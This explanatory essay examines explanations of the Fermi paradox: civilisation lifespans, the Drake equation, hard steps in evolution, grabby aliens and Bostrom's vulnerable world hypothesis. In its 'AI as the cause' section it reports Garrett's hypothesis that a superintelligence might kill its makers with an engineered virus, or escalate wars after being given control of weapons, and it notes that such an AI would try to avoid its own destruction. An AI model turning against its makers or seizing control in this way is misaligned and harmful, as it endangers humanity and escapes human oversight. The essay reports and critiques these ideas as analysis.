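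Finding life elsewhere matters here only if that life began independently of ours. In 1996 a team of scientists claimed to have found traces of microbes in a meteorite from Mars, and Hanson pointed out that if life had travelled between Mars and Earth, we would know little more than before. Most researchers now think non-biological processes can explain the supposed traces. In 2025 NASA scientists reported finding minerals and organic matter in a Martian rock. Microbes might have produced them, but so might ordinary chemistry, and nobody has brought the sample to Earth to check.

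The other recent claim concerns K2-18b, a planet larger than Earth orbiting a red dwarf star. In 2025 a team using the James Webb Space Telescope reported possible traces of a gas that on Earth comes mainly from living things. Other astronomers reanalysed the data and judged the signal too weak to count as a detection. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, still describe the evidence only as possible signatures of life. Confirmed life there would be worse news than microbes on Mars, because it is much harder for living things to travel between stars than between neighbouring planets.

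### How long could civilisations last?

Rahvar and Rouhani also made the calculation behind the limit of about 5,000 years on the typical lifespan of civilisations. They assume that the Galaxy has a million Earth-like planets, that each can support life for 5 billion years, and that each produces exactly one technological civilisation in that time. A new civilisation then appears somewhere in the Galaxy once every 5,000 years on average:

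5,000,000,000 years ÷ 1,000,000 planets = 5,000 years per civilisation

The average number of technological civilisations alive at any time is their average lifetime divided by 5,000 years. We know of only one, our own. If there is usually no more than one, the average lifetime can't exceed 5,000 years.

The limit is proportional to the number of planets, which nobody knows well. Rahvar and Rouhani consider anything from 100,000 to 10 million plausible.

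| Earth-like planets in the Galaxy | Longest average lifetime |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50,000 years |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 years |
| 10,000,000 | 500 years |

The recent estimate that they cite has a central value of 250,000 planets, which gives 20,000 years.

A much larger uncertainty comes from the assumption that every such planet produces a civilisation. Rahvar and Rouhani defend it on the grounds that life appeared quickly on Earth and that evolution tends to increase complexity, but both observations come from one planet. If only one planet in a thousand produces a civilisation, the limit rises from 5,000 years to 5 million, and if ours is the only civilisation the Galaxy has ever had, there is no limit.

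Rahvar and Rouhani stress that their figure of 5,000 years is a constraint, not a prediction. Civilisations might last much less than that, or last longer without being noticed. If two exist at once, they will typically be about 20,000 light-years apart, and a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need some 200,000 years to make the trip. Rahvar and Rouhani accept that lifetimes between 5,000 and 100,000 years are fully consistent with the silence. On their main assumptions, a lifetime of 100,000 years would mean about twenty civilisations in the Galaxy now. The 5,000-year limit therefore follows from assuming that we are alone at present, and the silence by itself allows longer lifetimes.

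Where the limit does apply, it allows few exceptions, because a small long-lived minority can dominate the average. In Sagan's estimate, the few per cent of civilisations that last 100 million years would be enough to raise the average to hundreds of times the limit. Someone who believes that life and intelligence arise easily therefore can't also believe that a sizeable minority of civilisations are long-lived and detectable.

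### AI as the cause

The astronomer Michael Garrett has proposed that AI ends nearly all civilisations. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), he argues that any technical civilisation will develop AI early and improve it much faster than it learns to live on other planets. It would therefore face superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than its makers, while all its members still live on one planet.

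Garrett describes two ways AI could lead to catastrophe. Before AI becomes superintelligent, rival groups may give it control of their weapons, and it could act so quickly that a limited conflict turns into a nuclear war. Later, a superintelligence might come to see its makers as a nuisance that uses up energy and space, and kill them, for example with an engineered virus. A civilisation on several planets might survive a disaster on one of them, because the others could learn from it. But Garrett expects a self-sustaining settlement beyond Earth to take many decades and possibly centuries, while superintelligence could arrive within a few decades.

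From this he infers that civilisations typically last 100 to 200 years after they become able to communicate. In The Conversation, he gave a figure of less than 100 years, counting from 1960, when people could first exchange signals between the stars, to 2040, his estimated date for superintelligence. He bases this figure on Earth alone, and partly on a forecast, but applies it to every civilisation in the Galaxy.

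Garrett says his figure is consistent with the failure of searches for alien signals, but this is weak evidence for it. On his optimistic assumptions, one new civilisation appears each century, so lifetimes of 100 to 200 years leave one or two in the Galaxy at a time. If civilisations lasted 10,000 years, there would be about a hundred, scattered among a hundred billion stars, and present searches could easily miss all of them. Garrett points out that today's radio telescopes see only a small part of the sky at once. He also notes that biologists often put the chance of intelligent life many orders of magnitude lower than astronomers do, in which case the lack of signals can be explained without AI.

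The main objection is that an AI that destroyed its makers would still exist. Garrett concedes that machines would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread throughout the Galaxy. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) replies that searches should then detect signs of the machines, and they haven't. One reader commented that it seems illogical for AI to help with space technology but never explore space itself. In Hanson's argument, machine intelligences are among the most likely colonists, and it makes no difference to a distant astronomer whether they serve their makers or have killed them.

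Takeover by AI could, then, be a catastrophe for a civilisation without being a Great Filter. We can infer little from the silence about how likely takeover is. If AI usually spreads between the stars, whether or not its makers survive, an empty sky suggests that few civilisations ever build such AI, perhaps because they die out first or because few civilisations have ever existed. It doesn't show that those that do build it are safe.

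Garrett takes the lack of visible machine civilisations as further evidence that something stops civilisations within a few centuries. If AI is what stops them, it must almost always destroy itself along with its makers. He describes in The Conversation how competing military systems could fight a war that wipes out everyone, including the AI. This is easiest to imagine while AI still depends on people for power and spare parts, but in that case the direct cause of extinction is war, and AI is only one of the war's causes. A superintelligence that could run its own industry would have as much reason as anyone to avoid being destroyed.

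Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, thinks the real filter is a falling birth rate. He expects the world average to settle at about 1.35 children per woman, which would reduce humanity to about 10 million people by 2550 and fewer than 10,000 soon after 3000. He argues that intelligent species elsewhere would also learn to control reproduction and would prefer other activities to raising children. Their machines would remain unconscious tools that never act on their own, and would stop working once nobody was left to use them.

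This explanation avoids the problem of the surviving AI but needs two doubtful assumptions. The first is that a machine must be conscious to copy itself, though plants reproduce without being conscious. The second is that low birth rates would last for many centuries in every group within every species. Hanson's evolutionary argument applies here as well, since any group that kept having large families would eventually make up most of the population.

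Settling other planets, Garrett's remedy, may not be much of a defence either. Another reader of Centauri Dreams remarked that if people could reach a space colony, a superintelligence would get there first. The remedy is more convincing against a war fought on one planet than against a hostile AI that can travel.

### Quiet civilisations

The remaining reply to the objection is that AI civilisations exist and we can't see them. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) describes the astronomer Sergey Popov's argument that civilisations will become so complex that they hand their largest decisions to AI. If the wish to settle the Galaxy comes mostly from prestige and romance, a rational AI may see no point in settling it.

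Ivliev agrees about prestige but thinks there are good reasons to send something. A civilisation confined to one star can lose everything in a single disaster, and storing copies of its knowledge elsewhere would guard against that with little effort. He considers a 10-kilogram probe travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a square kilometre of solar collectors in space could gather within hours. At one launch a year, it would take 10,000 years to send a probe to each of the roughly 10,000 target systems within 100 light-years. If each probe could build a few more from local materials, their descendants could cross the Galaxy in about 10 million years.

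Ivliev argues that such a programme is worthwhile when pV > c. Here p is the chance over a billion years of a disaster that would destroy a civilisation with no backup, V is the value it places on its survival and knowledge, and c is the cost of the probes as a share of its energy budget. Since c is tiny, almost any civilisation that cares about its future should find the programme worthwhile, and even one old civilisation that did could seed a large region by itself. Ivliev therefore regards universal refusal to expand as a strong assumption, and thinks that AI makes the silence more puzzling.

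This kind of expansion could be very hard to see. Small probes that hibernate for long periods, avoid inhabited planets and limit their own copying would not dim any stars. Astronomers have looked for the waste heat of civilisations that use most of the energy of a star or galaxy. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, reports that several such searches using infrared satellites found none. Those results are evidence against civilisations that use energy on that scale, but they hardly reduce the likelihood of less conspicuous ones.

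Ivliev nevertheless concludes that no old civilisation with self-extending industry in space ever arose within reach of us, because we would otherwise expect to find its probes in or near the Solar System. He places the filter before that stage, which he guesses is 50 to 200 years ahead of humanity, so the filter could still lie in our future. His conclusion is stronger than his evidence. He admits that people have barely begun to look for alien artefacts, and the quieter the probes are, the more easily we could have missed them. Ellery suggests that alien machines might have built nuclear reactors on the Moon, which would have left unusual ratios of elements, but that traces of asteroid mining would be hard to distinguish from the effects of natural processes.

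Civilisations might also go quiet without trying. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, returned to the silence a year after his paper on AI and offered a very different explanation, in which civilisations may be abundant and long-lived but detectable only briefly. He assumes that we can detect a technology from the time it becomes strong enough to notice until it has improved by a factor of a million, when something unfamiliar replaces it. A million is about twenty doublings, so the detectable period lasts roughly twenty times as long as technology takes to double:

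| Time for technology to double | Detectable period |
|---|---|
| 100 years | about 2,000 years |
| 25 years | about 500 years |
| 5 years | about 100 years |
| 1 year | about 20 years |

Earth offers some support for this. Drake had already noticed that the planet was becoming harder to detect, and Garrett adds that the switch from a few powerful antennas to billions of weak, directional devices took less than fifty years. He expects AI to speed up such changes.

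In 2025 he uses the same equation as in 2024, with the same rate of one new civilisation per century, and again gets one or two detectable civilisations. But he now attributes the end of the short detectable period to a change of equipment instead of the civilisation's death. The two outcomes look the same in the radio surveys.

Quietness, too, must be nearly universal to explain why we see nobody. Garrett points out that slowly developing civilisations would stay detectable for longer, and that some might leave powerful beacons running for thousands of years after moving on to other technology. Any civilisation that uses a great deal of energy must also get rid of the heat, however advanced its radios are. Bostrom can't rule out a universe full of civilisations that all keep out of sight, but he considers it unlikely, just as he doubts that they all stay at home, because a single exception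 would be enough for us to see somebody.

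## The view that the improbable steps are behind us

Explaining the silence by universal self-destruction, restraint or quietness assumes that many civilisations have reached our stage. Each explanation is hard to believe because it must then hold for almost all of them. If hardly any civilisations have reached our stage, the silence is unsurprising and is little evidence of how long civilisations survive. The main obstacle in Hanson's filter would then be behind us.

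### Why best guesses mislead

People who use the Drake equation usually choose a best guess for each factor and multiply the guesses together. Sandberg and colleagues argue that this habit makes the silence look like a paradox. In their imaginary example, the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star is the product of nine factors, each known only to lie between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

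They then had a computer repeatedly pick each factor at random from its range. This time the galaxy was empty in 21 per cent of cases. The average number of civilisations was still 100, but most of that average came from cases in which most of the factors happened to be high. When two or three factors are close to zero, the product is very small, and the other factors can't make up for it because none of them can exceed 0.2.

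To apply this to the real equation, Sandberg and colleagues first used other people's disagreements as a measure of uncertainty. They collected dozens of published estimates and recombined them at random, taking the number of planets from one author, the chance of life from another, and so on. They also made their own judgement of what scientists know about each factor:

| Factor | Range used |
|---|---|
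| Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 |
| Fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Suitable planets per system | 0.1 to 1 |
| Fraction of those on which life starts | from nearly 1 down to far below 1 in 10⁵⁰ |
| Fraction of those that produce intelligence | 0.001 to 1 |
| Fraction of those that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| L, in years | 100 to 10 billion |

They gave each order of magnitude equal weight within most of these ranges, so L was as likely to lie between 100 and 1,000 years as between a million and 10 million. For the origin of life, they used a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on one origin per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

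The case for such great uncertainty about how often life begins rests on separate estimates of time, volume and reaction rate. Suitable conditions may have lasted ten million years or ten billion. The chemistry may have worked throughout a deep body of water or only in thin, heated films, which could change the available volume by a factor of 10²⁰. The largest uncertainty is how often the right reaction happens in a given volume. If life needs a long molecule to come together by chance, the waiting time grows exponentially with the molecule's length, so a modest change in the assumed length changes the estimated wait enormously.

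The results give a substantial chance that we are alone, even before anyone looks at the sky:

| Basis of the estimate | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimates, recombined | 30% | 10% |
| Their own ranges | 52% | 38% |
| Their own ranges, after finding no signal from 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| Their own ranges, after finding no settlement of our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

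The 38 per cent figure comes almost entirely from the width of the curve for the origin of life. With a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude instead of fifty, the same calculation gives only about a 1 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Sandberg and colleagues centred the curve on a high rate, and they report that raising the centre by another ten orders of magnitude makes little difference.

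Anyone who rejects their conclusion must therefore claim to know a good deal about how life starts. *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology* (Bertolami, 2025) gives each step from planets to civilisations a probability of at least one in ten, given the earlier steps. This assumption rules out a rare origin of life, and nobody yet understands the chemistry well enough to justify it.

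The silence also changes our estimates of the separate factors, especially the most uncertain ones. Sandberg and colleagues' median for the fraction of planets with life falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on which observations they include. Their median for L falls by a factor of about two at most. They conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence that we will soon die out.

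This reassurance could be temporary. Sandberg and colleagues say the conclusion can change if uncertainty about the past steps shrinks to less than seven orders of magnitude. Finding life that began independently of ours would remove most of the uncertainty about life's origin. Sandberg and colleagues therefore largely agree with Bostrom that fossils on Mars would be bad news, but they think no such evidence has been found yet.

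### Carter's argument from timing

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that intelligent life is rare, using only the date it appeared on Earth. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) summarises his reasoning before disputing it. Intelligent life took about 5 billion years to appear on Earth, and the Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion years in total. It is odd that these figures are within a factor of two of each other, because evolution and the nuclear reactions inside stars seem unrelated.

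Carter asked how long evolution would typically need to produce intelligent observers if it had unlimited time. If it needed much less than 10 billion years, we should have appeared when the Earth was much younger. If it needed about 10 billion, the match with the lifetime of a star like the Sun would be a coincidence. If it needed far longer, most planets would never produce observers, and those that did would tend to produce them fairly late in the time available. This roughly matches when we appeared, so Carter concluded that evolution usually runs out of time before it produces intelligent observers.

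He suggested that the delay came from one or two hard steps, meaning transitions that would take, on average, much longer than a planet stays habitable. Hanson illustrates such steps with an example about picking locks. You have one hour to open five locks in order by trial and error. Each dial on a lock has ten numbers, so every extra dial makes the lock take ten times longer to open. You will open all five in about one in ten thousand attempts. The last column shows the average time each lock takes in those successful attempts.

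| Dials on the lock | Expected time (hours) | Average time when all five open (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.24 |

When you do open every lock within the hour, the lock that should take 100 hours opens as quickly as the one that should take 10, and on average 0.24 hours are left. This is because a very hard lock is about equally likely to open at any moment in the hour. Its difficulty determines how often you succeed, but not when the lock opens in the attempts that succeed. The hard locks and the time left over therefore each take up a roughly equal share of the hour.

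The chance of completing n hard steps in order within a time T follows from the same reasoning:

P ≈ Tⁿ ÷ (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the expected waiting times for the steps. The chance rises as T to the power n, so with six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce a civilisation. The formula also predicts how the frequency of cancer rises with age, because cancer typically needs six or seven rare mutations in the same cell.

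The lock example weakens the common argument that life must start easily because it appeared early on Earth. If several hard steps had to fit into Earth's history, the first had to happen early on any planet with observers.

It also limits what Carter's argument can show. We may be able to infer from the dates of past steps how many were hard, but not how hard they were, since a step with an expected wait of 50 billion years would leave much the same record as one of 50 trillion. Hanson needs a filter of around 10²² to explain the silence. The fossil record would look the same whether five hard steps supplied that much or fell far short of it.

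### Counting the hard steps

Carter's first candidates were the origin of the genetic code and the "final breakthrough in cerebral development". He stopped at two because more steps would have placed us closer to the end of the Sun's life. Later models suggested that the Earth will become too hot, or its air too poor in carbon dioxide, for plants within 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. By those estimates, 70 to 80 per cent of the available time has passed, which suggests more than two steps. Carter revised his count in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

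Mills and colleagues surveyed the proposals and found five especially popular candidates:

1. The origin of life
2. Photosynthesis that releases oxygen
3. Complex cells, the kind that make up plants and animals
4. Many-celled animals
5. *Homo sapiens*

The average gap between these events is 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. The gaps are a little too regular for the model, although its supporters count the regularity in its favour. If five hard steps fell at random within the available time, the gaps should typically vary by about 85 per cent of their average, whereas these vary by between a quarter and a half. The difference could be luck, since there are so few gaps, or people may tend to choose milestones that are far apart.

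*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates the number of hard steps, n, from two gaps that don't depend on choosing milestones. The paper assumes that the total time available, 5.4 billion years, is divided equally among the steps and the time left over. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after the Earth became habitable, which implies about 12 hard steps. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which implies about 4. The paper uses 6 as a middle value and treats anything from 3 to 12 as plausible.

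An estimate that depends so heavily on which gap one uses isn't very reliable. In 1998 Hanson counted seven to nine steps and predicted that the Earth would stay habitable for only about 0.3 billion more years. Later forecasts of a longer habitable period fit a smaller number of steps better.

### Civilisations that expand

Hanson and colleagues used the rule about T and n to ask why we appeared so early in the universe's history. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last about 2,000 times as long. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for ten times as long as the Earth is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. Nearly all civilisations should therefore appear in the distant future, around small, long-lived stars. If some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, we are among the first 1 per cent.

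Their explanation is that latecomers won't get a chance. Some civilisations expand quickly, visibly change every region they occupy, and prevent new civilisations from arising there. They will eventually fill the universe, so anyone who appears in an empty region must appear before then. Hanson and colleagues call these civilisations "grabby". Their model has three parameters:

- **The power n.** They estimate it from the number of hard steps in Earth's history and use 6 as their middle value.
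- **The rate at which grabby civilisations appear.** They assume that humanity might soon become one, which makes today a typical date for such a civilisation to begin. The present age of the universe, 13.8 billion years, then fixes the rate to within about a factor of two.
- **The speed of expansion.** On their estimates, grabby civilisations already occupy 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and many would look larger than the full Moon if we could see them. We see none. If they expand at more than about half the speed of light, the explanation is that they arrive soon after the light that would reveal them, so most places from which they would be visible are already occupied.

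The model predicts that each grabby civilisation will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now. Under this model, the silence is consistent with many successful civilisations, as long as they begin extremely far apart.

Civilisations that stay quiet, whether they die young or never leave home, must be more common than grabby ones if each grabby civilisation began as a quiet one. Suppose that one in R quiet civilisations becomes grabby. With n at 6, and if quiet civilisations last a million years on average, Hanson and colleagues calculate how large R must be before we should expect even one of them in various places:

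| Where we expect one quiet civilisation | R must exceed |
|---|---|
| Active anywhere in the universe, at a time we could now be seeing | 1,000 |
| At any time in our Galaxy's past | 10,000 |
| Active in our Galaxy now | 10 million |

The better our chance of spreading through space, therefore, the less likely we are to find neighbours. If humanity has even a one in a hundred chance of expanding, our Galaxy has probably never held another civilisation. If astronomers did detect one nearby, R would probably be in the millions, and our own chance of expanding would be tiny. The model doesn't estimate R, and it is equally consistent with half of all civilisations at our stage going on to expand or only one in a thousand.

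The weakest part of the argument is its starting puzzle, that we seem to have appeared early. Planets around small stars may be uninhabitable, because many keep one side permanently facing the star and are exposed to violent flares. If so, most of the long future should be left out of the calculation, and we are not so early. Hanson and colleagues reply that these problems would have to rule out small stars almost completely to remove the puzzle, and that life could take very different forms on planets covered by ocean, for example. Nobody has found life on any planet of this kind, so the question is open. The model also treats our date as typical of civilisations about to expand, which is a lot to infer from one example.

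### Evolution without hard steps

Carter could think of no reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed, so he assumed it had not been. Mills and colleagues reject this assumption. They reply that geology offers several reasons for a delay, the clearest of which is oxygen.

For roughly the first half of Earth's history, the air contained almost no oxygen. Oxygen reached a stable level close to today's only about 400 million years ago, 91 per cent of the way through that history. The highest permanent settlements suggest that people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of the present level. An open fire needs about 88 per cent, so nobody could have built an industry based on burning fuel much earlier. In this account, humans appeared late because the Earth could not have supported them for most of its history.

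This changes Carter's coincidence. If the period suitable for humans began 400 million years ago and will last another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years, we appeared between a sixth and a third of the way through it. That is roughly the timing to expect if evolution needed no great luck after the oxygen arrived.

The other evidence for hard steps is that each candidate seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer three explanations that don't require the step to be improbable. It may have happened several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out without a trace. The first lineage to succeed may have filled the available space and kept out later ones. Or the step may have destroyed the conditions that made it possible, as when living things filled the air with oxygen, which prevented life from starting again in the same way.

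Photosynthesis shows how evidence of a repeated evolutionary step could disappear. Plants and algae can photosynthesise because, more than a billion years ago, an ancestor swallowed a bacterium and kept it alive inside its own cell. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing separately, only about 100 million years ago. Three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the event had happened twice.

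Human intelligence may not be so improbable either. Crows and octopuses use tools, and Neanderthals may have been nearly as capable as us before they disappeared, perhaps because of competition with our species. But none of these animals built a technological civilisation, so they show only that some of the abilities needed to build one are common.

The case is much weaker for the earliest steps. Oxygen can't explain when life began or when photosynthesis evolved, because both came before there was much oxygen in the air. For photosynthesis, Mills and colleagues suggest that the oceans may first have had to cool from above 70°C, though they note that many climate models put the early temperature between 0 and 40°C. For the origin of life, they cite an estimate that life could have started at least ten times with only one lineage surviving, but this isn't evidence that it started more than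 once. Mills and colleagues could be right about everything after photosynthesis even if the origin of life is almost impossibly rare. Sandberg and colleagues are more uncertain about how often life begins than about any other factor.

Environmental delays and hard steps can coexist. In Hanson and colleagues' model, a delay shortens the time available but leaves the rule about T and n unchanged. The improbable event could also have been geological. Mills and colleagues think oxygen was bound to build up once photosynthesis existed, but they accept that the right starting conditions, such as a planet's mass and chemistry, might be uncommon. They describe their account as a testable alternative to Carter's and don't claim to have disproved his.

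The debate has continued since *Science Advances* published their paper in 2025. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) discusses their model but proposes the genetic code and symbolic language as bottlenecks, a pair very similar to Carter's original two.

Telescopes may help settle whether there were hard steps. If photosynthesis is one, astronomers should find few Earth-like planets with oxygen-rich air, even if simple life is common. If there are no hard steps, both oxygen and signs of technology should be common on older Earth-like planets.

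That last prediction raises the problem of survival again. Mills and colleagues say that the Great Filter depends on the hard-steps model, so they present their criticism as a problem for both. But Hanson's argument doesn't depend on the unlikely step being in the past. If none of the past steps was hard, his filter is more likely to lie ahead. Mills and colleagues say that most people who search for alien signals aren't surprised to have found none, since they have searched so little. That is a reasonable explanation for the absence of radio signals, but a weaker one for why no civilisation has filled the Galaxy.

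### What an early filter leaves open

If life begins rarely enough to explain the silence, the silence no longer gives us a reason to expect disaster. But a galaxy with no other civilisations also has no survivors whose example could reassure us that the danger can be overcome.

Earth's past can't provide that comfort either. Hanson treats surviving the present danger as a step that a civilisation passes or fails within a short time, with no second attempt. Such a step affects how many civilisations succeed, but not the timing of the steps before it. The fossil record would therefore look the same whether 99 per cent or 1 per cent of civilisations at our stage survived.

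The figures from Sandberg and colleagues show how little the silence changes estimates of L, the average lifetime of civilisations, if life is likely to be rare. Their starting range for L puts a 25 per cent chance on an average of less than 10,000 years. When they add the absence of settlers, it becomes almost certain that we are alone in the Galaxy, yet the median for L stays at a million years. That median comes from the range they assumed at the start, not from any study of weapons or AI. Someone could be certain that life began only once in the observable universe and still consistently believe that humanity faces a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe every century.

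## The view that the danger does not end

The fourth view is that no civilisation ever becomes permanently safe, however well it handles the dangers it faces now. The main argument for it is a doubt Thorstad raises in *High risk, low reward*: if new technology is what makes the present dangerous, further invention should keep the risk high or raise it, unless we soon become much better at managing it.

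Old dangers also tend to remain when new ones arrive, because people don't forget how to build nuclear weapons when they learn to engineer viruses. Suppose each century adds one new technology that carries a lasting risk of 1 per cent a century. The risk is then 1 per cent in the first century and nearly 10 per cent in the tenth. The chance of surviving all ten centuries is 58 per cent, and the chance of surviving twenty is 12 per cent.

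Inventions can also protect people. Thorstad's argument shows that anyone who expects the risk to fall needs to give a reason, but not that new dangers will outpace new defences. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false", but in the later version he says only that it lacks good support. The weaker claim is safer, because he reaches it by criticising three arguments for the hypothesis, which could be true even if those arguments are poor. He also leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the danger.

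### The vulnerable world

Thorstad's argument concerns technology in general, whereas Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considers whether a single invention could ruin a civilisation. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks we have avoided one so far by luck rather than care, and we cannot un-invent a technology once we have it.

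His main example is an imaginary history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. In reality, after the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to make.

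Szilard could not have kept this secret for long. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why. If the American government had closed every physics department, students would have wondered what the secret was, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have discovered it anyway. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed offenders on the spot. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the other, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody has the means to build a bomb. The survivors would still remember how to build one, and the danger would return once their descendants could make sheet glass and electricity again.

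The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". The present world is in this condition, which has three features:

- **Limited policing.** States can't watch people closely enough to reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone strongly opposes.
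- **Limited global governance.** No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts for over a decade. He set the threshold far below extinction because he wanted to know what would justify drastic precautions, and he thinks a disaster of this size might. A stricter version of the hypothesis refers to existential catastrophe, and someone could accept the ordinary version but reject the stricter one. Bostrom leaves open whether the ordinary version is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to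 be confident that it is false.

He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | Who causes the devastation | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups, because mass destruction has become easy | Nuclear weapons made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | A few powerful states, because they have strong incentives to attack | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to reply |
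| 2b | A great many people, each of whom does slight harm for some private benefit | Global warming of 15 or 20°C |
| 0 | People who use a technology without knowing that it carries a hidden risk | A physics experiment that converts the planet into strange matter |

In Type 1, the more harm each attack does, the harder it can be to carry out and still threaten civilisation. If five people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a germ that kills billions, civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed. Bostrom notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

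Type 2a doesn't require anyone to want destruction. During the Cold War, each superpower kept missiles on submarines that the other supposedly could not find, so neither could expect to strike first and escape retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, each side might have attacked out of fear that the other was about to. This may not have been a remote possibility. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who claimed that for a time American forces knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were.

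The nearest real case to Type 0 is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. Scientists expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Fortunately, the earlier calculation that the first atomic test would not ignite the atmosphere contained no such mistake.

Bostrom's hypothesis doesn't by itself imply that the danger never ends. A vulnerability closes if someone invents an affordable defence, and a civilisation that leaves the default condition could go on inventing even if there are more technologies to discover that would, by default, destroy it. The danger lasts only if civilisations can't or won't leave that condition. The hypothesis also doesn't show that most civilisations die. The laws of physics are the same everywhere, so a weapon that is easy to make here should be easy to make on other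 planets. But the default condition includes a "recognizably human" range of motives, and other species may not share that range.

### Policing, world government and oppression

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe, and thinks two of them have little promise as general solutions. The first, to stop inventing, would require ending almost all research worldwide, and he thinks the resulting stagnation could itself be an existential catastrophe. Developing protective technologies before dangerous ones would be more realistic, but it only postpones the danger if destruction remains easier than defence.

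The second is to change people's motives. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might reduce Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. We don't know how destructive a new weapon would be, so one person might be able to kill a million people, a billion, or anything in between. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only if there were enough of them before and too few afterwards. If the number needed could lie anywhere within four powers of ten, with each power equally likely, halving would prevent devastation in about 8 per cent of cases, because a factor of two is only about 0.3 of a power of ten.

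That leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom illustrates extreme policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send everything to AI systems. If these systems detect suspicious activity, an officer looks at the recording and can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. At about $140 per person per year, monitoring everybody would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

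Even perfect policing within each country would not stop states from attacking each other. Bostrom thinks preventing such attacks requires a global authority that can forbid the destructive use of a technology and enforce the ban. It could order all nuclear weapons dismantled and inspect every country, or keep an arsenal in case somebody cheated. Under his argument, a single dominant superpower could play this role. Some dangers would require both policing within countries and a global authority. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone.

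Bostrom himself raises the obvious objection that such powers could produce permanent oppression. A despot could use total surveillance to prevent any rebellion, and if people with a harmful ideology captured a world government, they might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Bostrom calls one such danger "turnkey totalitarianism" and quotes a warning from Sanchez about compulsory home cameras that officials may switch on only with a warrant. Officials might respect that rule for years, but the system would be hard to dismantle and could later fall into the hands of people who wanted to abuse it.

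Bostrom replies that good design could reduce this risk. The system could, for example, require several independent parties to agree before it operates, and show officials only the information they need. A careful system built in calm times might also prevent a worse one built in a panic. Waiting for a clear threat could be fatal, because the warning might come only hours or days in advance and the system would take years to build. Even if the system made totalitarianism more likely, he thinks that risk might be worth taking. But he doesn't claim that these powers would be desirable overall, and he says the objections need a fuller assessment than he gives them.

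The reply is most convincing if the alternative is extinction. It is much weaker if the alternative is devastation as he defines it, since humanity could recover from losing 15 per cent of its people but not, by definition, from permanent tyranny. The safeguards would also have to last. If the chance of somebody permanently capturing the system were 0.5 per cent each century, it would probably happen within about 140 centuries.

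### The condition for lasting survival

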